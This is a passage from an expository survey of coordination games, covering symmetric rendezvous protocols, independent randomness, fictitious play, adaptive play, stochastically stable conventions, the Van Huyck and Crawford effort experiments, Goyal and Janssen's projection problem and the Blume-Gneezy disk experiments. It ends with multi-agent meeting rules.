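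The hidden-choice figures for four or more options come from the strategies Cembrano and colleagues analyse, and a better strategy may exist. The gap widens because a player with no record of where the partner was has to search all the other places instead of going straight there.

A visible record also reduces the delay caused by the players starting out alike. If they had fixed roles, one could always wait and the other always move. With a visible record, they would then match by round two at the latest, after $2-1/m$ rounds on average, so having no roles adds less than one round to the average. With hidden choices, the mover has to tour the $m$ places while the other waits, which takes $(m+1)/2$ rounds on average, as Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni (2020) explain in *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph*. Without roles, the best known strategy for hidden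 choices takes about $0.33m$ rounds longer when $m$ is large.

### Why the players need independent randomness

Wait-or-move succeeds only when one player waits and the other moves, so the two players' coin tosses have to come out differently. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers with the same pseudorandom number generator might never coordinate. Such a generator produces its numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so two machines that share both the generator and the starting value always wait together or move together. If they choose different options in the first round, which can happen when they number the options differently, they fail to coordinate in every later round too.

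Partial dependence slows the players down. If their coin tosses agree with probability $s$, the players match with probability $1-s$ in each round after the first mismatch, and need $1/(1-s)$ more rounds on average. This gives the usual two rounds when the tosses are independent ($s=1/2$), and ten when they agree nine times out of ten.

Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, study leader election, in which identical machines have to single out one of themselves. Two mismatched players who have to decide which one moves face the same task. In their model, the machines post unsigned messages that all can read, and several machines may share a source of random numbers. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that the machines can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source supplies a single machine. Two machines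 therefore each need their own source. If they share one, their chance of ever electing a leader is zero.

They also show that such dependence occurs in practice, citing two findings. More than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random keys for secure remote login, and 1 in 172 of the RSA-based security certificates found online had a key that shared a factor with another certificate's key.

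AI agents that share a policy face the same problem. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) considers games in which identical agents have to act differently, and notes that without randomness they provably fail to reach the best payoff. One remedy is for each agent to generate and announce its own string of random bits. If the strings differ, any fixed rule for ordering them determines which agent does what. In wait-or-move, the players' visible choices serve the same purpose as these announcements.

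When the number of options is odd, loop avoidance guarantees a match by round $\lceil m/2\rceil$ whichever of the permitted options the players pick, so it works even for two machines with identical random numbers.

With an even number of options, the players can use a fixed difference between them instead of randomness. Goranko and colleagues suggest giving each player a patience threshold, the number of rounds the player repeats a choice when nothing changes. If one of two walkers on a pavement has a threshold of two rounds and the other of five, the less patient one steps aside in the third round and they pass. Neither walker needs to know the other's threshold. But if the thresholds are equal, both step aside in the same round, and they may never get past each other.

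## The case for simple adaptive learning

The optimal protocols require each player to work out which choices are still structurally equivalent given the history, and to trust the partner to do the same. People who learn to pass each other in a corridor presumably do neither, and on the adaptive view they don't need to. Each player responds to what others have been doing, and once the players match, both have a reason to repeat their choices.

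### Fictitious play

The best-known rule of this kind is fictitious play, which game theorists first used in the 1950s to compute equilibria. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, treat it as a model of learning. Each player starts with a weight $\eta_0(s)$ on every option $s$ of the partner and adds 1 to an option's weight whenever the partner picks it. If the partner has picked $s$ in $k_t(s)$ earlier rounds, the player expects $s$ in round $t$ with probability

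$$\mu_t(s) = \frac{\eta_0(s)+k_t(s)}{\sum_{s'}\big(\eta_0(s')+k_t(s')\big)}$$

and makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. In a choice matching game, this means picking the option with the largest weight.

If both walkers on the pavement start with more weight on left, they pass each other at the first meeting, and each success adds to the weight on left. Fudenberg and Kreps show more generally that once players reach an equilibrium in which each would lose by deviating, they stay there.

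But suppose that the first walker starts with weights $(0, 0.5)$ on the partner's left and right, and the second with $(0.5, 0)$:

| Round | First walker's weights | Second walker's weights | Steps (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | right, left |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | left, right |
| 3 | 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | right, left |
| 4 | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 2 | left, right |

The walkers swap sides in every round and never pass each other. Each goes left half the time, so each comes to believe that the other goes left with probability $1/2$. These beliefs are correct for the coin-toss equilibrium, in which the walkers would pass in half of their meetings on average. Several theorems establish that fictitious play converges in games like this one, but they concern the frequency of each action, which does converge here. Fudenberg and Kreps use a similar example to argue that convergence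 of frequencies is the wrong test of learning, since players who failed in every round would almost certainly notice the pattern.

The failure occurs for any weights where the walkers lean in opposite directions and each walker's two weights differ by less than 1, so that a single observation reverses the leaning. Unequal payoffs prevent it. If matching on the left had twice the payoff of matching on the right, a walker would go left whenever the partner seemed more than $1/3$ likely to go left. If the walkers always collided, their frequencies of going left would add up to 1. These could not both stay at $1/3$, so both walkers would eventually go left together.

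With the weights in the table, the situation is unchanged if we swap the two walkers and also swap left and right. A deterministic rule turns mirror-image records into mirror-image choices, which produce another mirror-image record. The walkers won't break this symmetry by observing each other for longer, but a little randomness in either walker's choices would break it.

Larger coordination games can trap players even without such a delicate balance. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, imagine two lovers who may not speak but can ride a merry-go-round once a day. Each picks one of $m$ pairs of horses. Sitting side by side is worth 6 to each. Sitting on opposite sides of the circle, where they can still see each other, is worth 5 to one and 4 to the other. For any odd $m$ of at least seven, some starting records lead them to chase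 each other round the circle forever, taking turns to move one place. They also move less and less often, because a growing record takes longer to outweigh. In one example with seven pairs, the first seating arrangement lasts 8 days and the twentieth lasts 99,719.

### Forgetting and sampling

Foster and Young attribute the failure to coordinate to two features of fictitious play. It has too little randomness and gives too much weight to the distant past. Forgetting alone does not solve the problem. Walkers who remember only the last round each copy the other's last step, so they keep blocking each other. In some two-by-two coordination games, players who fail to coordinate in the first round never do, however many rounds they remember.

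*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) adds randomness by giving players incomplete information. In its model, called adaptive play, each player looks at a random sample of $k$ of the last $m$ rounds and makes the best reply to what others did in that sample. Players sample independently, so two players with mirror-image records may still reach the same conclusion. If $k$ is at most half of $m$, they are certain to settle on a coordination equilibrium eventually. After $m$ identical successes in a row, every possible sample leads a player to the same choice, so the random sampling no longer affects play.

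The smallest case has $m=2$ and $k=1$, so that each walker copies one of the partner's last two steps, chosen at random:

1. Suppose that the walkers have collided twice, swapping sides in between. Each has now seen the partner go left once and right once, so each goes left with probability $1/2$, and they pass with probability $1/2$.
2. Suppose that they pass on the left. One walker has now seen the partner go left twice and will go left again. The other has seen one step each way, and goes left with probability $1/2$.
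3. If they pass on the left again, both have seen only left, and they keep to it from then on. Otherwise they collide, and their records once more contain steps to both sides.

If the walkers choose at random in the first round, they need 2.75 rounds on average to pass for the first time. Because an early success may not last, they collide 2.875 times on average before they settle for good. Walkers who toss coins until they succeed and then repeat the successful step collide only once on average.

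Young's model is more about societies than pairs. Different people play in each round, and they learn from what earlier players did. They need no common knowledge of the game and very little rationality.

### Which convention survives rare mistakes

A society that has settled on one convention stays there as long as everyone responds sensibly to the record of past play. Young also lets players occasionally make mistakes and choose at random. Enough mistakes at the same time can move a society from one convention to another, so it never settles permanently. But as mistakes become rarer, it typically spends almost all of its time at one particular equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

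Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reach a similar result for a finite population in which successful choices spread and individuals sometimes switch at random by mistake. The convention that survives is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag earns 4 with a stag hunter and nothing with a hare hunter, while hunting hare earns 3 with a stag hunter and 2 with a hare hunter. Stag is therefore the better choice only if more than two thirds of the others hunt it. In a population of 30 hunters who all hunt stag, about ten have to switch by mistake before the rest prefer hare. If all of them hunt hare, about twenty have to switch before the rest prefer stag. When each mistake has a small probability $\varepsilon$, twenty at once are far less likely than ten, so in the long run the population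 almost always hunts hare.

Each hunter earns 2 when everyone hunts hare and 4 when everyone hunts stag, so the surviving convention, hare, is worse for everyone. Mailath and colleagues find that in large populations playing symmetric two-option games like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. This is the equilibrium whose option does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. Harsanyi and Selten had given payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, and the dynamics here reverse that order. In the pavement game, it takes the same number of mistakes to overturn either convention, so mistakes favour neither.

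The count assumes that mistakes are equally likely under both conventions. If people used to hunting stag take more care and err with probability $\varepsilon^3$, ten of their mistakes are as rare as thirty ordinary ones, and stag survives instead. The switch between conventions may also take too long to matter in practice. If each of the 30 hunters errs one time in a hundred, at least ten err together about once in four trillion rounds. Over any realistic period, the population's starting point would determine which convention it follows.

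### Learning in the laboratory

Experiments by John van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil show how much the starting point and the type of game matter. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), they had groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly choose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student who chose effort $x$ earned, in dollars,

$$0.2\,N - 0.1\,x + 0.6,$$

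where $N$ was the lowest effort in the group. The students could not talk, and normally learned only $N$ after each round. Every common effort level is an equilibrium. If everyone chooses 7, each earns \$1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns \$0.70. A student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns \$0.10.

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of the students chose level 7 in the first round and only 2% chose level 1. But within ten rounds, 72% of students had reached level 1. The 72% figure and several others below come from *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991).

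A second set of experiments, *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), used groups of nine and paid students according to the group's median effort $M$. The main version paid $0.1M - 0.05(M-x)^2 + 0.6$ dollars, so students did best by staying close to the median, and higher medians were better for everyone. In a later experiment, 18 students bid in each round for nine places in this game. The results were:

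| Game | Players | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort counts | 14–16 | 72% at level 1 within ten rounds |
| The same, but effort costs nothing | 14–16 | 84% at level 7 in the first round, 96% by the fifth |
| The same, with the cost restored | 14–16 | 84% at level 1 within five rounds |
| Lowest effort counts, new partner each round | 2 | Slow convergence, with little or no trend |
| Median effort counts | 9 | Groups settled at their first median, and all six missed the best equilibrium |
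| Median effort counts, places auctioned | 9 of 18 bidders | All eight groups reached level 7 within three to five rounds |

The behavior of the median groups fits the case for precedent, since they kept to whatever the first round happened to produce. The groups paid by the lowest effort are evidence against that case, because most students dropped to level 1 soon after the cost of effort returned, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose level 7 while effort was free.

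Their caution was reasonable given the size of the group. Suppose that each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 then pays more than choosing 1 only if the probability that they all choose 7 is above $1/2$. With one partner, $p$ has to be above 50%, but with 14 it has to be above 95%. The auction made it easier for the players to trust each other. They bid the price of a place up to a level they could recover only at the best equilibrium, so anyone who bought one had reason to expect the other buyers to choose 7.

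### Why the initial spread of beliefs matters

Crawford's 1995 paper, *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, explains these differences with a single learning rule. Each player's effort $x_{it}$ moves from its previous value towards the latest group result $y_{t-1}$, which is the minimum in one game and the median in the other:

$$x_{it} = \alpha_t + \beta_t\,y_{t-1} + (1-\beta_t)\,x_{i,t-1} + \zeta_{it}.$$

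Here $\beta_t$ is the weight that players put on the latest result, and $\alpha_t$ is any common trend, which fades over time. The random term $\zeta_{it}$ varies between players because they may draw different conclusions from the same result. Its mean is zero, and its spread $\sigma_t$ shrinks as the players learn to predict each other. The players start with efforts $x_{i0} = \alpha_0 + \zeta_{i0}$, so $\sigma_0$ measures how much their first guesses vary.

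Suppose that players adjust fully ($\beta_t = 1$), with no trend after the first round. Then everyone aims at the last result and misses it by $\zeta_{it}$. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest effort among 15 players is on average 1.74 standard deviations below their target. The next round starts from that minimum, and the new minimum is lower again. The expected end point is

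$$\alpha_0 - 1.74\,(\sigma_0+\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\cdots).$$

A group that starts around level 5.5, with a spread of 1.5 levels that halves every round, falls by 5.2 levels and hits the bottom of the scale. If the initial spread is half as large, the group falls by 2.6 levels and stops near level 3. The median of a symmetric distribution is at its centre, so groups paid by the median have no such drift. Crawford shows that when players are paired with changing partners, a player's best reply is the median effort of the whole population, which explains why those pairs show no trend either.

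Both groups may therefore start with the same average belief and settle on very different outcomes, even though no one is uncertain by then. Crawford estimated the model's parameters from the experiments and found a large initial spread that declined steadily to zero. Once the differences die out, the group stays where it is, unlike in models with continuing mistakes, where a population can always escape from a convention.

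The students were also more sophisticated than the simplest learning models allow. Under reinforcement learning, players repeat choices that have earned high payoffs, without working out what the best reply would have been. Crawford reports that such a model adjusts about ten times too slowly to match the experiments. His own rule also relies on a shared scale, because players can only move "towards 3" together if 3 means the same effort to all of them.

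### Learning from success or failure alone

Some agents can't see what their partners chose. The small radio devices in a wireless sensor network, for example, have little memory and may find out only whether an exchange worked. *Simple Decentralized Algorithm for Coordination Games*, by Mihaylov, Tuyls and Nowé, proposes a rule for such agents called win-stay lose-probabilistic-shift. After a success, an agent repeats its choice. After a failure, it switches with probability $\alpha$.

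The shift has to be random because two walkers who always switch after a collision will collide forever, which is also why fictitious play failed on the pavement. With $\alpha=1/2$, the rule amounts to tossing a coin after each collision, and no structural protocol can be faster on the pavement.

Mihaylov and colleagues first tested the rule on networks of agents that met in random pairs and chose between two options. It reached full coordination faster than three alternatives, including Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action.

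With more options, the missing information becomes costly. Suppose that an agent in $CM_m$ who shifts picks one of the other $m-1$ options at random. After a failure, the next round succeeds with probability

$$\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m-1}+\frac{\alpha^2(m-2)}{(m-1)^2}.$$

The best value is $\alpha=(m-1)/m$, which makes every option equally likely in the next round. The rule then amounts to guessing until the first success, which takes $m$ rounds on average.

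### Speed, memory and the quality of the outcome

Agents that can see their partner's last choice can do much better with hardly any more memory. Suppose that after a failure each player copies the partner's last choice with probability $1/2$ and otherwise repeats their own. Copying is the best reply to what the partner just did, so this rule is one-round learning with random inertia. It also gives the players the same chances as the wait-or-move protocol, since each picks one of the two tried options with equal probability. Players with no theory of symmetry can therefore achieve the shortest possible expected time to coordinate in every choice matching game except those with three or five options.

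| Rule | What a player has to remember | 2 options | 3 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift, best $\alpha$ | Own last choice and whether it worked | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Adaptive play, $m=2$, $k=1$ | Partner's last two choices | 2.75 | 3.33 | 4.15 |
| Copy the partner half the time | Both players' last choices | 2 | 2.33 | 2.8 |
| Fastest structural protocol | Whatever the protocol uses | 2 | 1.67 | 2.8 |

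The numbers are the average rounds up to the first success, when players pick their first option at random.

With three options, the learners lose time because they never consider the untried option. A player who expects the partner to behave as before has no reason to choose an option the partner has never chosen. Choosing it takes the kind of reasoning about symmetry that loop avoidance uses. None of the adaptive rules in the table can provide loop avoidance's guarantee for odd numbers of options, because there is always a chance that the players' random choices won't match.

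Adaptive learning has a more serious weakness when some matches are worth more than others. Haller and Crawford assume that players aim for the best attainable outcome, which in the effort games means choosing level 7 from the first round. Learners start from whatever they believe about each other, and once they all choose level 1, anyone who tries a higher level alone earns less.

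## Does reason alone tell agents how to read the history?

A player who copies the partner's last move, or follows the partner's most frequent choice, uses a fixed rule to turn the record into a decision. Rational players have to work out what the record implies about the next round. Goyal and Janssen argue that reason alone can't settle this, and that players learn to coordinate only if they already share a way of extrapolating from past play.

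The philosopher David Lewis discussed the same difficulty in *Convention* (1969). Lewis explains many conventions by precedent. People notice what worked last time, expect each other to notice it too, and so do it again. One of his examples is the dropped phone call, where both people want to talk but only one should ring back. Suppose Ann phoned Bob last week, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Bob phones Ann, and the line goes dead again. If the precedent was "the original caller rings back", Bob should ring, but if it was "Ann rings back", Ann should.

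Lewis accepted that a past case resembles a new one in countless ways, so any choice would follow precedent in some respect. On his account, precedents work because people happen to notice the same resemblances and ignore the rest. This shared tendency is a fact about human psychology, so players who share only their rationality can't count on it.

### What players can infer from a success

Goyal and Janssen consider two players who play the pavement game forever, see every choice, and can communicate only through their choices. Each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A strategy counts as rational if it is a best reply to some belief about the partner's strategy, and if this belief fits everything that has happened so far. The argument then goes as follows:

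1. Rules such as fictitious play treat the partner's behaviour as a fixed pattern. Rational players know that this is false, because the partner is learning too.
2. More sophisticated learners can still fail forever. Suppose that one walker always goes left and the other always goes right. After each collision, each may expect the other to see the problem and switch next time, in which case it is best to stay put. No finite number of collisions refutes this expectation.
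3. Suppose that they do pass once, on the left. One walker may now expect both of them to keep left, while the other expects them to alternate between left and right. Both expectations fit the record, and walkers who act on them collide at the next meeting.
4. Further successes don't remove the problem. Any finite record fits infinitely many plans for continuing it, and these plans disagree about the next round.

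Goyal and Janssen call this the projection problem, after Nelson Goodman's work on induction. They compare it to Gilbert's argument that a precedent alone gives a rational player no reason to conform. Conforming is best only if the partner conforms, and the partner has no independent reason to conform either.

Players can fail to coordinate even when both want the best outcome for the pair. Goyal and Janssen consider players who are rational in an extended sense, meaning that each looks for a pair of strategies that would be best for both and then does their own part in it. This is enough if there is only one such pair. On the pavement, though, repeating and alternating are equally good after the first success. If one player always repeated and the other always alternated, they would pass each other only at every second meeting. Haller and Crawford assume that the players end up with an optimal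 pair of strategies, but Goyal and Janssen object that each player can choose only their own strategy.

Most people would presumably repeat, because that is the simpler plan. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) presents a similar theory, in which players focus on strategies that are both efficient and simple, and reports experiments that support it. But what counts as simple depends on how the players describe their choices.

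Goyal and Janssen use a version of a puzzle by Goodman to show that reason alone does not tell agents how to read the history. One player calls the options TOP and BOTTOM. The other calls them TOTTOM and BOP, where TOTTOM means TOP up to a certain round and BOTTOM afterwards, and BOP means the reverse. If the players match in that round and both decide to repeat their choice, they fail to match in the next round, and each can accuse the other of having switched.

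Even ordinary descriptions that fit the same history can imply different actions later. Suppose two walkers pass each other by each keeping left, one heading north on the west side and the other heading south on the east side. The next day they meet again, each heading in the opposite direction from before. If the first walker keeps left again and the second keeps to the east side again, both will be on the east side and they will collide.

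### Too many good options after a failure

Failures can create the same ambiguity. In Kuusisto and Rönnholm's $CM_5$ example, the players fail with $a$ and $b$ and then with $b$ and $c$, which leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$ each structurally unique.

A player can find a reason for more than one of these. The first player may choose $b$ because it is the only option they have in common. The second may notice that the first has just copied an earlier choice, expect this to happen again, and stay with $c$, so they fail a third time. They also fail if both continue as before, with the first copying and the second trying something new. If each picks one of the three unique options at random, they match with probability $1/3$, even though they know three ways to guarantee a match.

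The walkers who have just passed each other for the first time are in the same position. "The side we used" and "the other side" are both structurally unique, and either works if both choose it. Structural uniqueness therefore doesn't settle which side to choose, and the walkers need some further reason to prefer one.

### Learning with the right prior

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, seems to show that rational learning is enough. In their model, each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the partner might follow in the whole repeated game. Each player makes a best reply to these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule after every round. A strategy includes the partner's reaction to every possible history, so it stays the same while the partner learns. This answers the first step of Goyal and Janssen's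 argument.

The theorem requires each player's prior to give some probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening under the players' actual strategies. If every prior does, the players' predictions become accurate, and play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. A prior can meet this requirement by containing a "grain of truth", that is, by giving some probability to the partner's actual strategy.

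Goyal and Janssen use an example like the following to show how much depends on this grain. Suppose that the second walker always goes right. The first walker believes that the second will go right for $n$ rounds and then left forever, where $n$ can be any whole number from zero upwards and has probability

$$P(n)=\frac23\cdot\frac1{3^n}.$$

The first walker thinks the chance that the second walker will go right again is only $1/3$, no matter how often the second walker has gone right before. So the first walker goes left every time and they collide forever, even though the first walker applies Bayes' rule correctly after each collision.

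Now suppose that the first walker also gives a probability of 1% to "always right" and scales the other probabilities down to a total of 99%. After $t$ collisions, the probability of "always right" has become

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/3^t},$$

which is 21% after three collisions and 45% after four. At that point the walker expects a step to the right with probability 63% and goes right too. They pass at the fifth meeting and at every later one.

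Goyal and Janssen ask where the 1% comes from. An infinitely repeated game has uncountably many strategies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Players who picked their priors without guidance would almost certainly leave out their partner's actual strategy. To avoid this, players need a shared understanding of which strategies are too unusual to consider, and Goyal and Janssen regard that understanding as a convention.

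The counting argument is not decisive, because only countably many strategies can be described in finitely many words, and a prior could cover them all. But a best reply to such a prior may itself be impossible to describe in finitely many words. If so, two players who both reason this way will each play a strategy that the other's prior leaves out.

Even suitable priors don't guarantee a match, because tossing a coin forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Later work by Kalai, Lehrer and others somewhat weakens the requirement on priors. A player whose beliefs are spread around the partner's true strategy can still learn to predict the near future. Goyal and Janssen accept that the conventions players need may then be vaguer.

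A small shared assumption can make the history much easier to read. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, gives an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 100 for 20 rounds. If they match, each earns that number, and otherwise each loses 500. They expect to match on 5, but each thinks there is a tiny chance that the other can only choose one particular number. If one player unexpectedly chooses 100 in the first round, that player looks stuck on 100, so the other chooses 100 from the second round on. Each earns 1,400 in total, compared with 100 if both had stayed at 5.

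The partner draws this conclusion only because both players assume that an unusual player sticks to one number. If they instead assumed that unusual players pick a new number at random every round, a single choice of 100 would give the partner no reason to follow. Goyal and Janssen conclude more generally that social scientists can explain how some conventions arise only by taking others as given.

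### The reply from uniqueness

Kuusisto and Rönnholm agree with Goyal and Janssen that players need a convention when several protocols are equally good. But they proved that every two-player choice matching game except $CM_4$ has a single protocol with the shortest expected time, and argue that rational players should adopt it. The idea behind this reply is the philosopher David Gauthier's principle of coordination. As Rasmusen quotes it, the principle applies when exactly one outcome is both optimal and a best equilibrium. If people take each other to be rational and to "share a common conception of the situation", each should do their part in that outcome.

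Goyal and Janssen accept this reasoning for players who are rational in the extended sense. They say such players can solve $CM_3$, because the only optimal plan is to go to the untried place and then stay there. They list far fewer solvable games than Kuusisto and Rönnholm do, because Goyal and Janssen's players continue after the first success.

With six or more options, for example, players who miss each other in round one do best by keeping to the two options they have tried. When they eventually match on one of these, both options are structurally unique, as "where we met" and "the other one we tried", and the players again have to choose between repeating and switching. With five options, there is a single best plan only if the players are patient enough to prefer the untried options after a mismatch. (Goyal and Janssen state this condition as a low discount factor. But the players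 are in effect choosing between three meeting places and two, so the untried options are better only if $\delta$ is above $1/2$.)

Kuusisto and Rönnholm's players stop at the first match, so they never have to interpret a success. Their reply works for players who need to match only once, but it doesn't tell players how to stay matched.

The exception, $CM_4$, shows how players can fail when there is no unique optimum. After a first mismatch, they coordinate equally fast on average whether they both stay with the tried options or both move on to the untried ones. If one stays and the other moves on, they are certain to fail in round two. All four options are then distinguishable, but the players have no reason to prefer any of them.

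The reply also requires the players to have the same aim. Suppose that one player in $CM_7$ wants the shortest average time and uses wait-or-move, while the other wants a guarantee and uses loop avoidance, and that neither changes course:

1. They match in round one with probability $1/7$.
2. If they don't, the first player keeps to the two options from round one, while the second works through the untried ones. Rounds two to five are all certain to fail.
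3. By then every option is distinguishable from the others, so loop avoidance no longer favours any of them. The second player picks at random from all seven, which gives the players a $1/7$ chance of matching in each round and takes seven more rounds on average.

Their expected time is

$$\frac17\cdot 1+\frac67\,(5+7)=\frac{73}{7}\approx 10.4$$

rounds, compared with 2.71 if both use wait-or-move and 3 if both use loop avoidance. Always guessing at random would take only seven. Two reasonable aims can therefore lead to a worse result than no plan at all.

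In $CM_5$ both aims favour loop avoidance, but a player who wants the best chance of coordinating in the next round would still use wait-or-move. The history with three structurally unique options can arise when one player uses wait-or-move and the other uses loop avoidance. The first moves to the partner's old choice, as wait-or-move permits, and the second tries a new option, as loop avoidance requires.

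Each player must also believe that the partner ignores names and reasons the same way. In $CM_3$, a friend who goes to the untried place will never meet a partner who has learned that lost people should stay where they are. The best reply to such a partner is to go where the partner was. The optimal protocol is a best reply to itself, but so is guessing at random in every round. Choosing a protocol is thus another coordination problem, and having a single optimal protocol helps only if players treat its being the best as a decisive reason to choose it. Gilbert's objection to payoff dominance applies here too.

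Finally, the players have to find the optimum. This is easy in a choice matching game once someone has done the proofs, but Kuusisto and Rönnholm note that working out the symmetries of a large game can be computationally hard. They suggest wait-or-move, a fast protocol that players can find immediately in any two-player win-lose game. Players who use it give up the unique optimum in some games, so they again have to expect each other to make the same compromise.

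### Whether people find and use the optimum

Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested people on a task with a single best answer. They showed students a disk divided into five equal sectors, two black and three white. One student chose a sector, and the experimenters marked it where nobody could see it. They then turned the disk by a random amount, sometimes flipped it over, and asked a second student to choose. Each student earned 20 shekels, then worth about \$5, if both chose the same sector, and nothing otherwise.

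The two friends at the lake with five huts face this same problem after they have missed each other once. The black sectors correspond to the huts they tried. Blume and Gneezy call the white sector equally far from both black ones the distinct sector. Players who both choose it always match, while players who both choose a black sector match half the time.

In some sessions, the students played with a partner. In others, each student played alone, choosing twice with a random turn of the disk in between, and earned the money by choosing the same sector both times. Thirty students took part in each session. The numbers who chose the distinct sector on their first attempt were:

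| | With a partner | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black sectors apart | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Black sectors adjacent | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Blume and Gneezy's raw data list 18 students instead of 17 in the upper right cell. With a partner, 12 students chose a black sector when the black sectors were apart, and 18 did when the black sectors were adjacent. Two students drawn at random from the same group would have matched about 24% of the time with the black sectors apart and 23% with them adjacent. They would have matched 20% of the time if both chose among the five sectors at random, and 100% if both made the optimal choice.

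Some students evidently didn't see the solution, since many failed to use it even when they played alone. Others probably saw it but doubted that their partner would. The difference between 11 and 17 students is only weak evidence for this by itself ($p = 0.06$). But in a later session, Blume and Gneezy ran the partner version with the black sectors apart on another 80 people, and only 18 chose the distinct sector. With these people included, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.00045$). With adjacent black sectors, the difference between 4 and 8 was not statistically significant.

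Students who found the distinct sector often had good reason to doubt that their partner would choose it. Choosing that sector wins whenever the partner also chooses it, while choosing one of the two black sectors wins only half the times the partner chooses black. When the black sectors were adjacent, a student who knew that the distinct sector was the unique optimum would have won 13% of the time by choosing it and 30% of the time by choosing black.

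Playing alone first seems to have made the solution easier to find. Students who had played alone with the black sectors apart then played once with a partner, and 24 of 30 chose the distinct sector, although they had received no feedback. In a separate session, students played with a partner first, which had no such benefit. When they then played alone, they made the optimal choice in only 30 of 60 attempts. Blume and Gneezy suggest that people who have to take both roles are more likely to look at the problem from the other side.

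Larger disks are even harder. Blume and Gneezy report that in their earlier study, *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, nobody chose the distinct sector when the disk had nine sectors and two of them were marked. The marks may have contributed to the failure by attracting attention to themselves. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found in several games that people readily coordinate on an option of a different kind when no option is prominent, but not when some are. The black sectors on the disk are prominent, and the places where two people have just failed to meet may be too.

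In all these tasks, the students saw a pattern that the experimenters had drawn and learned nothing about their partners. Blume and Gneezy also tested whether knowing about a partner's earlier choice can give players the trust they lacked. One student in each pair could either take \$6 for each of them or play with the five-sector disk, where a match paid each of them \$10. Since players who both choose black earn only \$5 on average, giving up the \$6 makes sense mainly for someone who has seen the distinct sector and expects the partner to choose it too. Among partners who knew about this decision, 45 of 77 chose the distinct sector, compared with 18 of 80 among those who didn't.

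The partners could thus learn something from the history without having agreed on how to interpret it, but the signal was unreliable. Of the 41 students who turned down the \$6 when their partners knew about the offer, 15 then chose a black sector.

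## More agents and limited observation

Three agents who can't talk want to meet at one of two places. Each picks a place at random in the first round, so at least two of them end up together. Under a rule from Goranko and colleagues, an agent with company stays where it is in the second round, and an agent alone moves to the other place. If only two agents met in the first round, the third now joins them, so all three have met by the end of the second round.

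Two agents with two places are playing the pavement game and are not guaranteed to succeed by round two. Three agents can fail only by splitting two against one, which makes the two places distinguishable. They therefore succeed in round one with probability $1/4$ and otherwise in round two, taking $7/4$ rounds on average, compared with 2 for a pair.

Adding agents makes it harder to coordinate by guessing, but it can make the history more useful. Eight agents who ignore the history and pick among five places at random would need $5^7 = 78{,}125$ rounds on average to all choose the same one. If they can all see where the others went, three rounds are always enough, as the section on majorities below explains.

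### Three kinds of visibility

Goranko and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- *Complete visibility:* after each round, every agent sees what all the others chose.
- *Local visibility:* agents see their own choices and those of the agents they are currently coordinating with, such as the people at the same meeting place.
- *Minimal visibility:* agents see only their own choices.

The rule for three agents needs only local visibility, since each agent only has to know whether it is alone. For two agents, local visibility is no better than minimal visibility, because the game ends as soon as they see each other. Until then, they learn only that they have not met, like the players in rendezvous search.

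### Joining the majority

The rule for three agents is a case of what Goranko and colleagues call the majority group principle. Agents in a largest group stay where they are, and everyone else joins a largest group. Under this principle, five agents choosing among three places always meet within three rounds. At worst, they start as two pairs and one agent alone. That agent joins one of the pairs, and the other pair then joins the group of three.

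The principle fails if all the agents are in groups of the same size, because then no one moves. Goranko and colleagues suggest that the agents choose at random in this case, possibly after waiting. If eight agents with five places break ties at random when deciding which group to join, they get stuck this way about one time in seven, either in two groups of four or in four groups of two.

Agents with complete visibility can do better by looking for a place that stands out, even if it isn't the most crowded. When five agents split two, two and one, only one place has a single visitor, so they can all go there and meet in round two. Eight agents with five places can use the same idea:

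1. In round one, everyone picks a place at random.
2. If some place had a number of visitors that no other place had, everyone goes there in round two. If there are several such places, everyone goes to the busiest of them.
3. There is no such place if the agents split 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 or 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. In both cases, exactly three places look alike, and everyone picks one of these three at random in round two. Eight isn't divisible by three, so at least one of the three gets a number of visitors that the other two don't. Everyone goes there in round three, again choosing the busiest if there are several.

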